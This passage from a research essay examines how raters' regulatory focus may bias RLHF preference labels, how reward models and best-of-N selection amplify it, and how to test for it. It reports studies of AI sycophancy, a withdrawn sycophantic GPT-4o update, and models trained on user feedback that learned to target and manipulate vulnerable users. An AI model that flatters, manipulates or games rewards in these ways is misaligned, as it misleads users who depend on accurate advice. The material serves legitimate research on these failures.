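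When responses differ more in quality, the better one would still win most comparisons even if it is mismatched. Its win rate would fall from 70% to 61%, or from 90% to 86%. A framing-fit effect of this size would therefore seldom make raters choose a plainly bad answer over a good one, but it could decide many close comparisons, which are common when both responses come from the same capable model.

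### When the raters lean one way

Suppose a developer collects many labels on the backup pair from equal numbers of promotion-focused and prevention-focused raters. With the 60% figure, the prevention-focused raters choose the vigilant answer 60% of the time and the promotion-focused raters choose it 40% of the time. These preferences cancel out, as in the earlier ratings example, so a reward model that fits the labels exactly gives both answers the same reward.

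If 70% of the raters have a prevention focus, the pool chooses the vigilant answer about 54% of the time:

$$0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.54$$

To reproduce this, the reward model has to give the vigilant answer a reward about 0.15 higher. It would take about 1,300 comparisons of such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference this small. Large feedback datasets have many times more comparisons, though they may contain few pairs that differ so cleanly in framing.

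With more than two responses, the Borda count ranking in Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem can differ from a ranking by average reward, because a rater who feels strongly about a response still gets only one vote per comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from choices alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar proof for methods that have no information about the annotators, and it needs only two responses and two types of user.

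For framing fit, a reward model trained on pooled votes learns nearly the same reward gap as the average of the raters' individual gaps. In the 70% example, the learned gap is 0.155 and the average is 0.156. The two would differ much only if some raters reacted to wording far more strongly than the persuasion experiments suggest. An average reward would be no better as a measure of quality, since it would include the same bonus for wording.

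*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to represent any pattern in them. Real reward models have to generalise from a sample, so a few labels can have a disproportionate effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing a list from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, but they raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Few other examples contained any information about lists. Similarly, the effect of framing fit would depend less on the share of the dataset it affects than on what the reward model can learn about framing from the rest of the data. Labels that split 54 to 46 would still have a much weaker effect than labels that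 always agree.

### When working conditions give raters the same focus

A pool of raters that is balanced in chronic focus can still lean toward promotion or prevention if the job induces that focus. Raters may become more vigilant if they lose pay for each mistake, or more eager if they earn bonuses for good work. Hiring more raters on the same terms wouldn't remove the bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a related bias, in which raters under sustained stress may come to favour responses that validate people's feelings. The paper has a hypothesis and an audit plan but no measurements, and most of the evidence it cites about stress comes from content moderation, not preference ranking. But its arithmetic applies to any state that affects many raters in the same direction.

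In one of its illustrations, 20% of labels come from raters in an altered state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. The overall preference for that kind of response then rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap moves by about 0.12. The same calculation works for an induced focus. Suppose a pool is half promotion-focused and half prevention-focused, and a pay rule moves two-fifths of the promotion-focused raters, or 20% of the pool, into a prevention focus. Each of them becomes about 19 points more likely to choose the vigilant backup answer, so the overall preference for it rises by about 4 points, as if the developer had hired a pool that was 70% prevention-focused. If the rule put every rater into a prevention focus, the reward model would learn the full gap of 0.39.

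Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this bias from the loss of precision that occurs when raters' errors are correlated. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the bias, but an auditor who treats the 1,000 raters as independent will report a margin of error less than a quarter of the correct one.

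Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts labels they kept out of training. If the same workforce produced those labels under the same pay rule, a reward model that has learned to favour vigilant wording will do better on the test.

### When each user has a reward model

Some researchers want reward models to fit individual users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model learns that the two responses are about equally good, which satisfies neither user. This is a reasonable objection to averaging preferences about formality, which people may want for its own sake. But averaging is useful for framing fit, because it removes a preference unrelated to the content.

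A personalised reward model keeps each user's preference for matched wording. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on a method in which all users share a set of directions along which responses can differ, and each user has their own weights for those directions. If one direction separated eager from vigilant wording, a promotion-focused user would get a positive weight on it and a prevention-focused user a negative one. These weights would correspond to $b f_i$ in the choice formula. With the 60% figure, each user's reward model would learn the full gap of 0.39 in favour of matched wording, even if the two kinds of user were equally common.

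From one person's choices alone, an analyst would need about 210 comparisons of equally good eager and vigilant responses to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference, and few users will supply that many. But *PerSPL* (2026), a personalised method, estimates a user's preferences from a small set of comparisons and other users' data, then predicts that user's labels for responses they never rated. Such a method could apply an apparent preference for vigilant wording to many more responses than the user rated. It could also be wrong about the user, especially if they were in a temporary prevention focus when they gave the ratings.

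Personalisation doesn't require a separate reward model either. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that placing a user's profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They measured agreement rather than framing, but the result shows that information about a user can change a model's answers without further training.

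### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

A reward gap of 0.15 has little effect on a single comparison, but developers use rewards to choose among responses many times over. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses two ways of doing this: reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model, and best-of-$N$ selection, in which the model writes $N$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

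In the ideal version of penalised training, a reward gap of $g$ multiplies the odds of the favoured wording by $e^{g/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes eager and vigilant answers equally often and equally well. With a gap of 0.15 and $\lambda = 1$, the trained model writes vigilant answers 54% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose them. With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, it writes them 82% of the time. For the full gap of 0.39, the two rates are 60% and 98%. A slight preference among raters can therefore become the model's usual style. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, and it can't amplify vigilant answers if the original model never wrote them.

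The effect on best-of-$N$ selection depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If ten responses are equally good and each is as likely to be eager as vigilant, the developer will almost always keep a vigilant one, however small the reward gap between the two wordings, because the scores differ only by wording. If quality varies, a better eager response can still score highest. The table gives the share of selected responses that are vigilant when candidate quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one reward point.

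| Responses to choose from, $N$ | Reward gap of 0.15 | Reward gap of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 54% | 60% |
| 10 | 56% | 65% |
| 100 | 60% | 73% |

These figures come from a simple approximation in which the log-odds of selecting a vigilant response equal the reward gap multiplied by the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, according to a table from the University of Washington. It grows slowly after that, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2\log N}$, which is about 3 for a hundred draws. The spread in quality can matter more than the number of responses. With ten responses and a reward gap of 0.15, halving the standard deviation of quality to 0.5 would raise the share of selected responses that are vigilant from 56% to 62%.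 As models improve and their answers to a prompt become more alike in quality, the same bias in the labels would have a larger effect on which answers developers keep.

Under the engagement account, best-of-$N$ selection can also favour the matched wording even if the reward gap is zero when averaged over good and bad answers. Selection nearly always keeps a good answer, and among good answers the matched wording gets a higher reward. Suppose all the raters have a prevention focus, vigilant wording makes their positive and negative reactions 25% stronger, and the reward model learns this pattern. If raters feel neutral about the average candidate, the best of ten responses will be vigilant about 59% of the time, even though the average vigilant response has no higher reward than the average eager one. Shapira and colleagues point out more generally that the result of strong optimisation depends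 on the highest rewards in each group, so comparing averages can miss the bias or get its direction wrong.

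## Evidence from trained models on whether rewarded wording becomes sycophancy

The calculations above assume that a model learns whatever its raters reward. Nobody appears to have tested this by training a model on labels known to contain framing fit. The closest evidence is about agreement with the user, which researchers have studied in people's ratings, reward models and deployed chatbots.

Whether framing fit would count as sycophancy depends on the definition. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for seeking human approval in unwanted ways, which can include phrasing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use it for agreeing with a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction. By that definition, neither backup answer is sycophantic, because neither endorses anything false. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk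 treat their stress-related bias as related to sycophancy but triggered differently. Framing fit is much like that bias, since it can affect a label even if the user has expressed no belief to agree with.

### Agreement in preference data

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices with the others held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

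No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. If matched wording raised ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, framing fit would raise the probability of being chosen from 50% to 56%, an effect comparable to that of the best-known bias in preference data. But framing fit partly cancels out when raters differ in focus, whereas a shared taste for agreement shifts everyone's labels in the same direction.

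Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each response agreed with them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable response was chosen than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
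|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to reward agreement, but the model may still learn to associate agreement with reward.

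The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the worrying one. Visitors to that site judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias would be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. The figure fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions. Framing fit could follow the same pattern, since a prompt reveals more about the rater's regulatory focus when the rater wrote it.

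Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward models score agreement higher than correction. For each question that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-$N$ selection from more candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This supports the part of the calculation in which optimisation enlarges a reward gap, at least for agreement.

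Sharma and colleagues tested directly whether people rate sycophantic answers as better. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated convincing answers that endorsed them. Crowdworkers without internet access compared these with answers that corrected the mistake and explained why. They tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually favoured the explained corrections, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the false answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. An explanation adds content, so a true answer without one should score somewhat lower, but still higher than a false answer.

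### When sycophancy appears in training

If raters' approval were the main source of sycophancy, training on preferences should make models clearly more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

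Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training.

This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause most of the sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't rule out some influence from human raters. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, many of the example answers were written by larger models that had already been through their own preference training. Preference data can also include labels from other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of people's ratings. In all three model families, the chosen responses were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on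 the models' internal activity.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a reason why studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy. They distinguish deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving up an answer when the user objects. In all five model families, the base models, which had not been trained as assistants, already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But the base models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept a correct answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Later versions gave it up more often. This habit appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in one family and increased it in another.

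A model's habit of matching its wording to the user could likewise have more than one source. People often answer a worried question in cautious language, and a model could learn to do the same from ordinary text. So even if a finished model gave vigilant answers to anxious users, that would not show that raters had rewarded it for doing so.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives more direct evidence that rewarding a pleasant manner can increase sycophancy. They trained a small model using scores from another language model, whose instructions emphasised either one of 20 values, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite for all 20 values, with an average of 39.9% compared with 36.9%. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps.

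However, they had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Some of the instructions also rewarded agreement directly. For social harmony, the judge was instructed to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, came closer to testing manner alone and found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

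### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later because its responses were sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem.

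OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong. It judged such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were unlikely to catch a problem that the same kind of rating had encouraged.

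This is the clearest case of user approval contributing to sycophancy in a deployed product, but the evidence is a company's early assessment of several simultaneous changes, not an experiment that varied only the ratings. The failure was also much broader than framing fit, since OpenAI reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some of these responses reinforced the user's existing mood, which may be relevant, but OpenAI did not report whether cautious and ambitious users received different wording.

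### Models that treat users differently

A model can exploit framing fit fully only if it adapts its wording to each user. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on approval can produce this kind of adaptation. They used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

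Such targeting is hard to detect, because a check of typical conversations would find almost nothing wrong. If a model can pick out one user in fifty, it could presumably pick out the much larger group who write with a prevention focus. But the reward for targeting that group would be much weaker if matched wording raises ratings by at most 0.3 standard deviations. No follow-up appears to have tested targeting by regulatory focus, or targeting of real users whose susceptibility the researchers had measured.

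Models can also treat users differently without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile belonging to someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user, not just to the presence of a profile. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

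The same experiments show that a user's manner can matter as much as their profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users whose messages discouraged disagreement, and 14% of the time with users who seemed open to it. The users were synthetic, so these rates may not apply to real conversations. OpenAI was more cautious about ChatGPT's memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

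### Wording and base models in reward scores

Framing fit can affect training only if the reward model responds to wording as well as content. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rejected Dialects* with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. They used software to translate 1,843 prompts and their paired responses into it from mainstream American English, then scored both versions with 17 reward models.

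All 17 reward models gave higher scores to the mainstream English versions, with standardised effects between 0.44 and 1.03. They were also less accurate at picking the better of two responses after translation into African American Language, by four percentage points on average. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, they gave higher scores to responses in mainstream English. A reward model can therefore favour one group's style for everybody, even over wording that resembles the user's own.

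The translations exaggerate the effect somewhat. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of African American Language rated text from part of the translation software as faithful in meaning but only moderately natural, and a reward model may reasonably give unnatural text a lower score. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine reward models gave significantly higher scores to African American Language and six to mainstream English. But those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models don't normally score.

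Mire and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy may partly reflect how little African American Language there is in preference data. A reward model can also inherit a bias from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "friends".

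To find out where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training but never disappeared. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the others.

The base model's existing leaning is a serious rival explanation for any preference for eager or vigilant wording in a reward model. If a reward model favours vigilant answers, the raters may have preferred them, or the base model may have leaned towards cautious language before any rater was involved. Christian and colleagues did not compare eager and vigilant wording, and their categories don't correspond to the two regulatory foci. Achievement has something in common with promotion, but relationships are not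 especially a matter of prevention. A base model's leaning can't explain a difference between the labels of two groups of raters, so evidence of framing fit has to come from those labels and not from the reward model alone.

### Is a preference for matched wording a mistake?

Good communicators suit their wording to the listener. If a cautious person prefers the vigilant backup answer, that may be a real preference, and a developer who removes it from the data overrules the people whose views the data should represent. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues more broadly that models should learn what individuals want instead of an average.

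The strength of this objection depends partly on why matched wording gets higher ratings. If a cautious reader finds the vigilant answer easier to follow, as the fluency account suggests, the higher score reflects a real benefit. If the reader mistakes a feeling of rightness for a quality of the answer, the score is less trustworthy. In the mug experiments, the effect disappeared once people had thought about how right they felt. We would not expect a settled preference to disappear this way, so the effect looks more like a preference constructed on the spot, in Ghafouri and colleagues' terms.

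The objection also depends on the rater being the listener. Paid raters usually judge answers that other people will read, and their regulatory focus may come from their working conditions. A promotion-focused user gains nothing from a model that has learned to suit raters who were worried about losing pay. The objection is much stronger when users rate answers to their own questions.

Even then, preferring matched wording leads to error if the wording hides a difference in accuracy or distorts the user's idea of the risks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* concedes a related danger. A model that has learned a person's preferences and vulnerabilities can identify the framings most likely to overcome that person's resistance, and could use them to change what the person wants.

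### The case of medical advice

Suppose a patient asks whether to take a drug that prevents heart attacks. Out of 100 similar people, ten would have a heart attack in the next decade without the drug and seven would have one with it. An answer can describe this benefit eagerly, as an increase from 90 to 93 in the number who stay well, or vigilantly, as a decrease from ten to seven in the number who have a heart attack. If both answers list the same side effects and the patient understands either equally well, the objection succeeds, because there is no good reason to deny a cautious patient the vigilant answer.

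Suppose the vigilant answer fails to mention that the drug interacts dangerously with another medicine the patient takes. A doctor would lower its rating by far more than matched wording could raise it. A rater without medical training might miss the omission and, with no framing fit, would then choose the dangerous answer about half the time. If matched wording raised ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, the top of the plausible range, a prevention-focused rater who missed the omission would choose that answer about 58% of the time.

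Errors like this don't automatically teach a model to give bad medical advice. Sometimes the matched answer will be the safer one, and if wording and accuracy are unrelated, the errors won't consistently favour worse advice. Each label then provides less information about accuracy. The danger is greater if training can raise the reward more easily by changing the wording than by improving the advice, because optimisation will then favour phrasing over substance. That would be sycophancy even by a fairly narrow definition.

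Mire and colleagues give an example in which wording changed which medical answer got the higher score. A user asked for help interpreting blood test results. When the responses were in mainstream English, one reward model gave the higher score to a response that explained the assistant's limits and recommended a health professional. When the same responses were in African American Language and the question was unchanged, the model gave the higher score to the one that cheerfully offered to review the results. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, and it concerns dialect, but the change in scores can't be defended as a reward for good communication.

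It is less certain that matched wording distorts perceived risk. The vigilant answer could state, accurately, that the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 30%. That sounds much more impressive than three fewer heart attacks per 100 people, and a cautious patient might rate it highly while overestimating the benefit. The rating would show that the patient liked the answer without showing whether they understood it. But in their vaccination experiment, Fridman and colleagues found no direct effect of fit on people's choices or their recall of the risks, so it is unclear how often matched wording itself would mislead anyone.

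If prevention-focused raters had supplied most of the labels, the model might give the vigilant answer to promotion-focused patients too. According to the persuasion research, those patients would on average find it slightly less convincing, and a few might turn down a drug they needed. Personalising the model would solve that problem, but it would also reward the model for learning which wording makes each patient approve of an answer, whether or not the advice is sound.

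## How to test a feedback dataset for the effect

An experiment on framing fit in preference labels could be small and inexpensive. The main difficulties are writing responses that differ only in framing and finding out each rater's regulatory focus.

### Writing the pairs

The researchers could write an eager and a vigilant answer to each of about 50 questions of the kind people ask chatbots. If they used only one pair, such as the backup answers, an odd phrase could decide the result. The two answers to each question should make the same claims, mention the same risks and be about the same length. Some questions, such as how to learn a language, should suit eager wording, and others should suit vigilant wording.

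A language model can write the answers, but a model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they asked for. They therefore compare the first rewrite with a second one that reverses the intended change, so the typos are corrected in both. For framing, the model would rewrite an eager draft as a vigilant answer, then rewrite that answer as an eager one. Raters would see only the two rewrites.

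Rewriting twice works only if the unintended changes are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for framing. The vigilant messages in the Italian and Australian experiments contained more negations, and a model writing about avoided losses will probably add them too. Rewriting twice wouldn't correct for these extra negations, because only the vigilant version would have them.

Researchers therefore need to check the pairs. Judges who don't know the purpose of the study can list the claims and risks in each answer and look for any without a counterpart in the other. They can also rate how clear and natural each answer is. The researchers then rewrite or drop the unequal pairs. Half the judges should be promotion-focused and half prevention-focused, since the fit between an answer's framing and a judge's focus could also affect judgments of clarity.

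### Running the comparison

Raters would complete a questionnaire on regulatory focus a few weeks before the task, mixed with unrelated questions. If they answered it on the day of the task, questions about hopes and duties might induce a focus or reveal the study's purpose. They would then choose the better answer in each pair, following the developer's usual guidelines. The researchers should randomise the order of the pairs and the position of the two answers, and include some ordinary comparisons to make the contrast in wording less obvious.

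A simple choice between the two answers is safer than a rating scale for the main test. *Self-regulatory focus* (Cabooter, Weijters and Warlop, 2025) found that promotion-focused people tend to give more extreme ratings. Suppose all raters slightly prefer the eager answer, and prevention-focused raters score it 5.4 and the other answer 5.0. If promotion-focused raters have the same opinions but go 25% further from the midpoint of 4, they give 5.75 and 5.25. $\Delta$ is then $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, even with no framing fit.

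Another group of raters could still score the answers one at a time, because the rating format can change the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes cases where people's scores and rankings of the same responses disagreed. When people explained their rankings, they focused on the differences between the responses, so ranking might make them notice framing more.

For rater $i$ and pair $j$, the main analysis would estimate

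$$\log\frac{P(\text{eager chosen})}{P(\text{vigilant chosen})} = a + b\,f_i + u_i + v_j$$

As in the earlier choice formula, $a$ is a shared taste for eager wording and $b$ is the strength of framing fit. The new terms are $u_i$, a personal taste unrelated to focus, and $v_j$, which allows for pairs that are not quite equal. The hypothesis is that $b$ is positive. Each choice compares the two framings, so $b$ measures the interaction of focus and framing, not the main effect of either.

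To test whether focus causes the choices, the researchers could also randomly assign another group of raters to tasks that induce either a promotion or a prevention focus. *Academic Social Comparison and Social Mindfulness* describes one procedure with two short tasks, followed by three questions to check whether the tasks worked.

### Choosing a questionnaire

The usual measure of regulatory focus is the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, which Higgins and colleagues published in 2001. Six of its 11 items measure promotion focus, for example by asking how often people have achieved things that made them want to work harder. The other five measure prevention focus, partly by asking whether people broke their parents' rules as children.

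Its reliability is acceptable but not high. Researchers usually report internal consistency, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when answers to a scale's items agree. *Gain +1 or Avoid −1* (Schmalbach, Zenger and colleagues, 2017) gives the original figures as .73 for promotion and .80 for prevention, and reports .61 and .78 for its own German version, with 1,024 participants. People's scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of at least .79 over two months according to *Genetic moderation of the association between regulatory focus and reward responsiveness*.

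The main alternative is the General Regulatory Focus Measure, by Lockwood, Jordan and Kunda. Summerville and Roese (2008), in *Self-report measures of individual differences in regulatory focus*, found that the two questionnaires were "largely uncorrelated". They argue that the General Regulatory Focus Measure defines focus by gains and losses, while the other questionnaire defines it by a person's ideals and duties. Fay, Urbach and Scheithauer (2019), in *What motivates you right now?*, gave both to 91 German students. The promotion scales correlated at .58 but the prevention scales at −.06, so a student's prevention score on one questionnaire barely predicted their prevention score on the other.

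Researchers studying framing fit can partly avoid this problem by subtracting each rater's prevention score from their promotion score. Fay and colleagues' correlations imply that, with all the scales standardised, the two questionnaires' difference scores correlate at about .47. This is higher than the prevention scales alone would suggest, mainly because students who scored high on Lockwood's prevention scale tended to score low on Higgins's promotion scale. But if framing fit depends on focus as defined by one questionnaire and the researchers use the other, they will still see only about half the effect. A 60% win rate for matched responses would look like 55%.

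Random error in the questionnaire answers also makes the effect look smaller. The original figures for the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire imply a reliability of about .70 for the difference score, low enough to reduce a 60% win rate to about 58%. But the 60% figure comes from studies that also measured motives imperfectly, so it already includes some of these losses, and researchers who start from it shouldn't subtract them in full.

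The best scale for the main test is probably the newer one that Fuglestad, Volz and colleagues (2024) present in *A new measure of regulatory focus*. They validated it on 14 samples totaling 4,867 people and designed it for people of different ages, races and genders. The older questionnaire would still be useful for comparing results with the persuasion experiments. Researchers should name their main scale in advance, because trying several gives them several chances to find a significant result.

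None of these questionnaires records a rater's focus during the task. Fay and colleagues asked 84 students about their focus four times a day for five days. Between 60% and 79% of the variation in the answers was within individual students, not between them. Fay and colleagues' scale has a version about "this very moment", which raters could complete at the end of a session.

### How many judgments the study needs

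Suppose raters in both groups choose the matched response with probability $p$. The promotion-focused group then chooses the eager answer with probability $p$, and the prevention-focused group with probability $1-p$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group must supply about

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2p(1-p)}{(2p-1)^2}$$

independent judgments. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For $p = 0.60$, $n$ is 94, and a standard correction for working with whole counts raises it to about 104. If the effect is half as large, so that matched responses win 55% of the time, the corrected figure is about 408. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the sample, which is why the choice of questionnaire matters so much.

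Twenty judgments from one rater provide less information than one judgment from each of 20 raters. A rater who likes brisk sentences, for example, may repeatedly choose the brisker answer, and these choices mostly reveal that one preference. If each rater makes $m$ judgments, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater within a regulatory-focus group, the study needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgments as it would with one judgment per rater. With 20 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.1, it needs 2.9 times as many.

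| Matched response wins | Independent judgments per group | Raters per group, at 20 judgments each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 104 | 16 |
| 58% | 162 | 24 |
| 56% | 285 | 42 |
| 55% | 408 | 60 |
| 53% | 1,119 | 163 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate it. At that value, even an unlimited number of judgments from one rater would be worth only ten independent ones, so recruiting more raters helps more than collecting more judgments from each. The smallest groups in the table are risky because a few unusual people could dominate them. Planning for 55% or less would be sensible, since 58% is the top of the plausible range.

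### Can matched wording outweigh a mistake?

The pairs described so far show whether framing can influence which of two equally good answers raters prefer. The study needs a second arm, in which one response contains a small error, to test whether framing can make raters prefer a worse answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses language models to make similar changes, worsening one attribute of an answer while changing the rest as little as possible.

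In the backup example, both correct answers could add that someone who copies their files weekly might lose up to a week's work, while the wrong versions would say a day's work. Raters would compare the wrong eager answer with the correct vigilant one, and the wrong vigilant answer with the correct eager one. In each comparison, the wrong answer's framing would match the focus of one group of raters but not the other. Some raters should also compare right and wrong answers with the same framing, to show how often people catch the error when the framing favors neither answer.

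Suppose the correct answer wins 70% of those same-framing comparisons. If framing fit makes matched responses win 60% of ties, the choice formula predicts that raters will choose the wrong answer 39% of the time when it matches their focus and 22% when it doesn't. About 125 independent judgments of each kind would be enough to detect that difference.

In this example, fit makes raters more likely to choose the wrong answer, but most still choose the correct one. The researchers could vary the size of the error to find the size at which raters choose a wrong matched answer and a correct mismatched one equally often. They could also ask raters afterwards to mark any mistakes they had noticed, to distinguish those who missed the error from those who saw it and preferred the answer anyway.

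### What existing datasets can show

An easier first step is to look for annotators who consistently favour one framing. This requires many labels from each annotator, linked by an ID. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2, which originally gave only average scores, now includes the individual annotations. An analyst can use these for this test only if they show which annotations came from the same person.

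With suitable data, the analyst would label responses as eager or vigilant, select pairs of similar quality and length, and estimate each annotator's preference for one framing over the other. Splitting each annotator's ratings in half and comparing the two estimates would show whether the preference is stable. A check like this is essential because PRISM's raters often scored the same text differently.

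The analyst could try to infer an annotator's focus from their writing, but current methods are poor at this. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2023), in *Prevention or Promotion?*, trained a classifier on German texts in which people described a promotion or prevention experience they had been asked to recall. It was right 93% of the time on similar texts but only 63% on tweets, where always answering "promotion" would have been right 71% of the time. Positive tone was also associated with promotion in all their datasets, so a classifier might mistake a cheerful annotator for a promotion-focused one.

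Some datasets include annotators' reasons, but these may not reveal the effect. If fit works by misattribution, a rater would sincerely say that the matched answer was clearer or more helpful. Existing data also suggest that raters rarely give framing as a reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) searched the written justifications for keywords and associated about half with correctness and nearly a third with length. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 raters were offered reasons drawn from 21 categories of preference and chose "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time.

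A stable split between annotators who favour eager answers and those who favour vigilant ones would therefore only suggest regulatory fit. Vigilant answers in ordinary data often contain more warnings, and some people want warnings. Culture could also explain the split. *Cultural Variability in the Attribute Framing Effect* measured regulatory focus in American and Korean samples while studying responses to framing. The best way to follow up on such a split would be to contact the same annotators again, give them the questionnaire and show them the matched pairs.

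### Results that would count against framing fit

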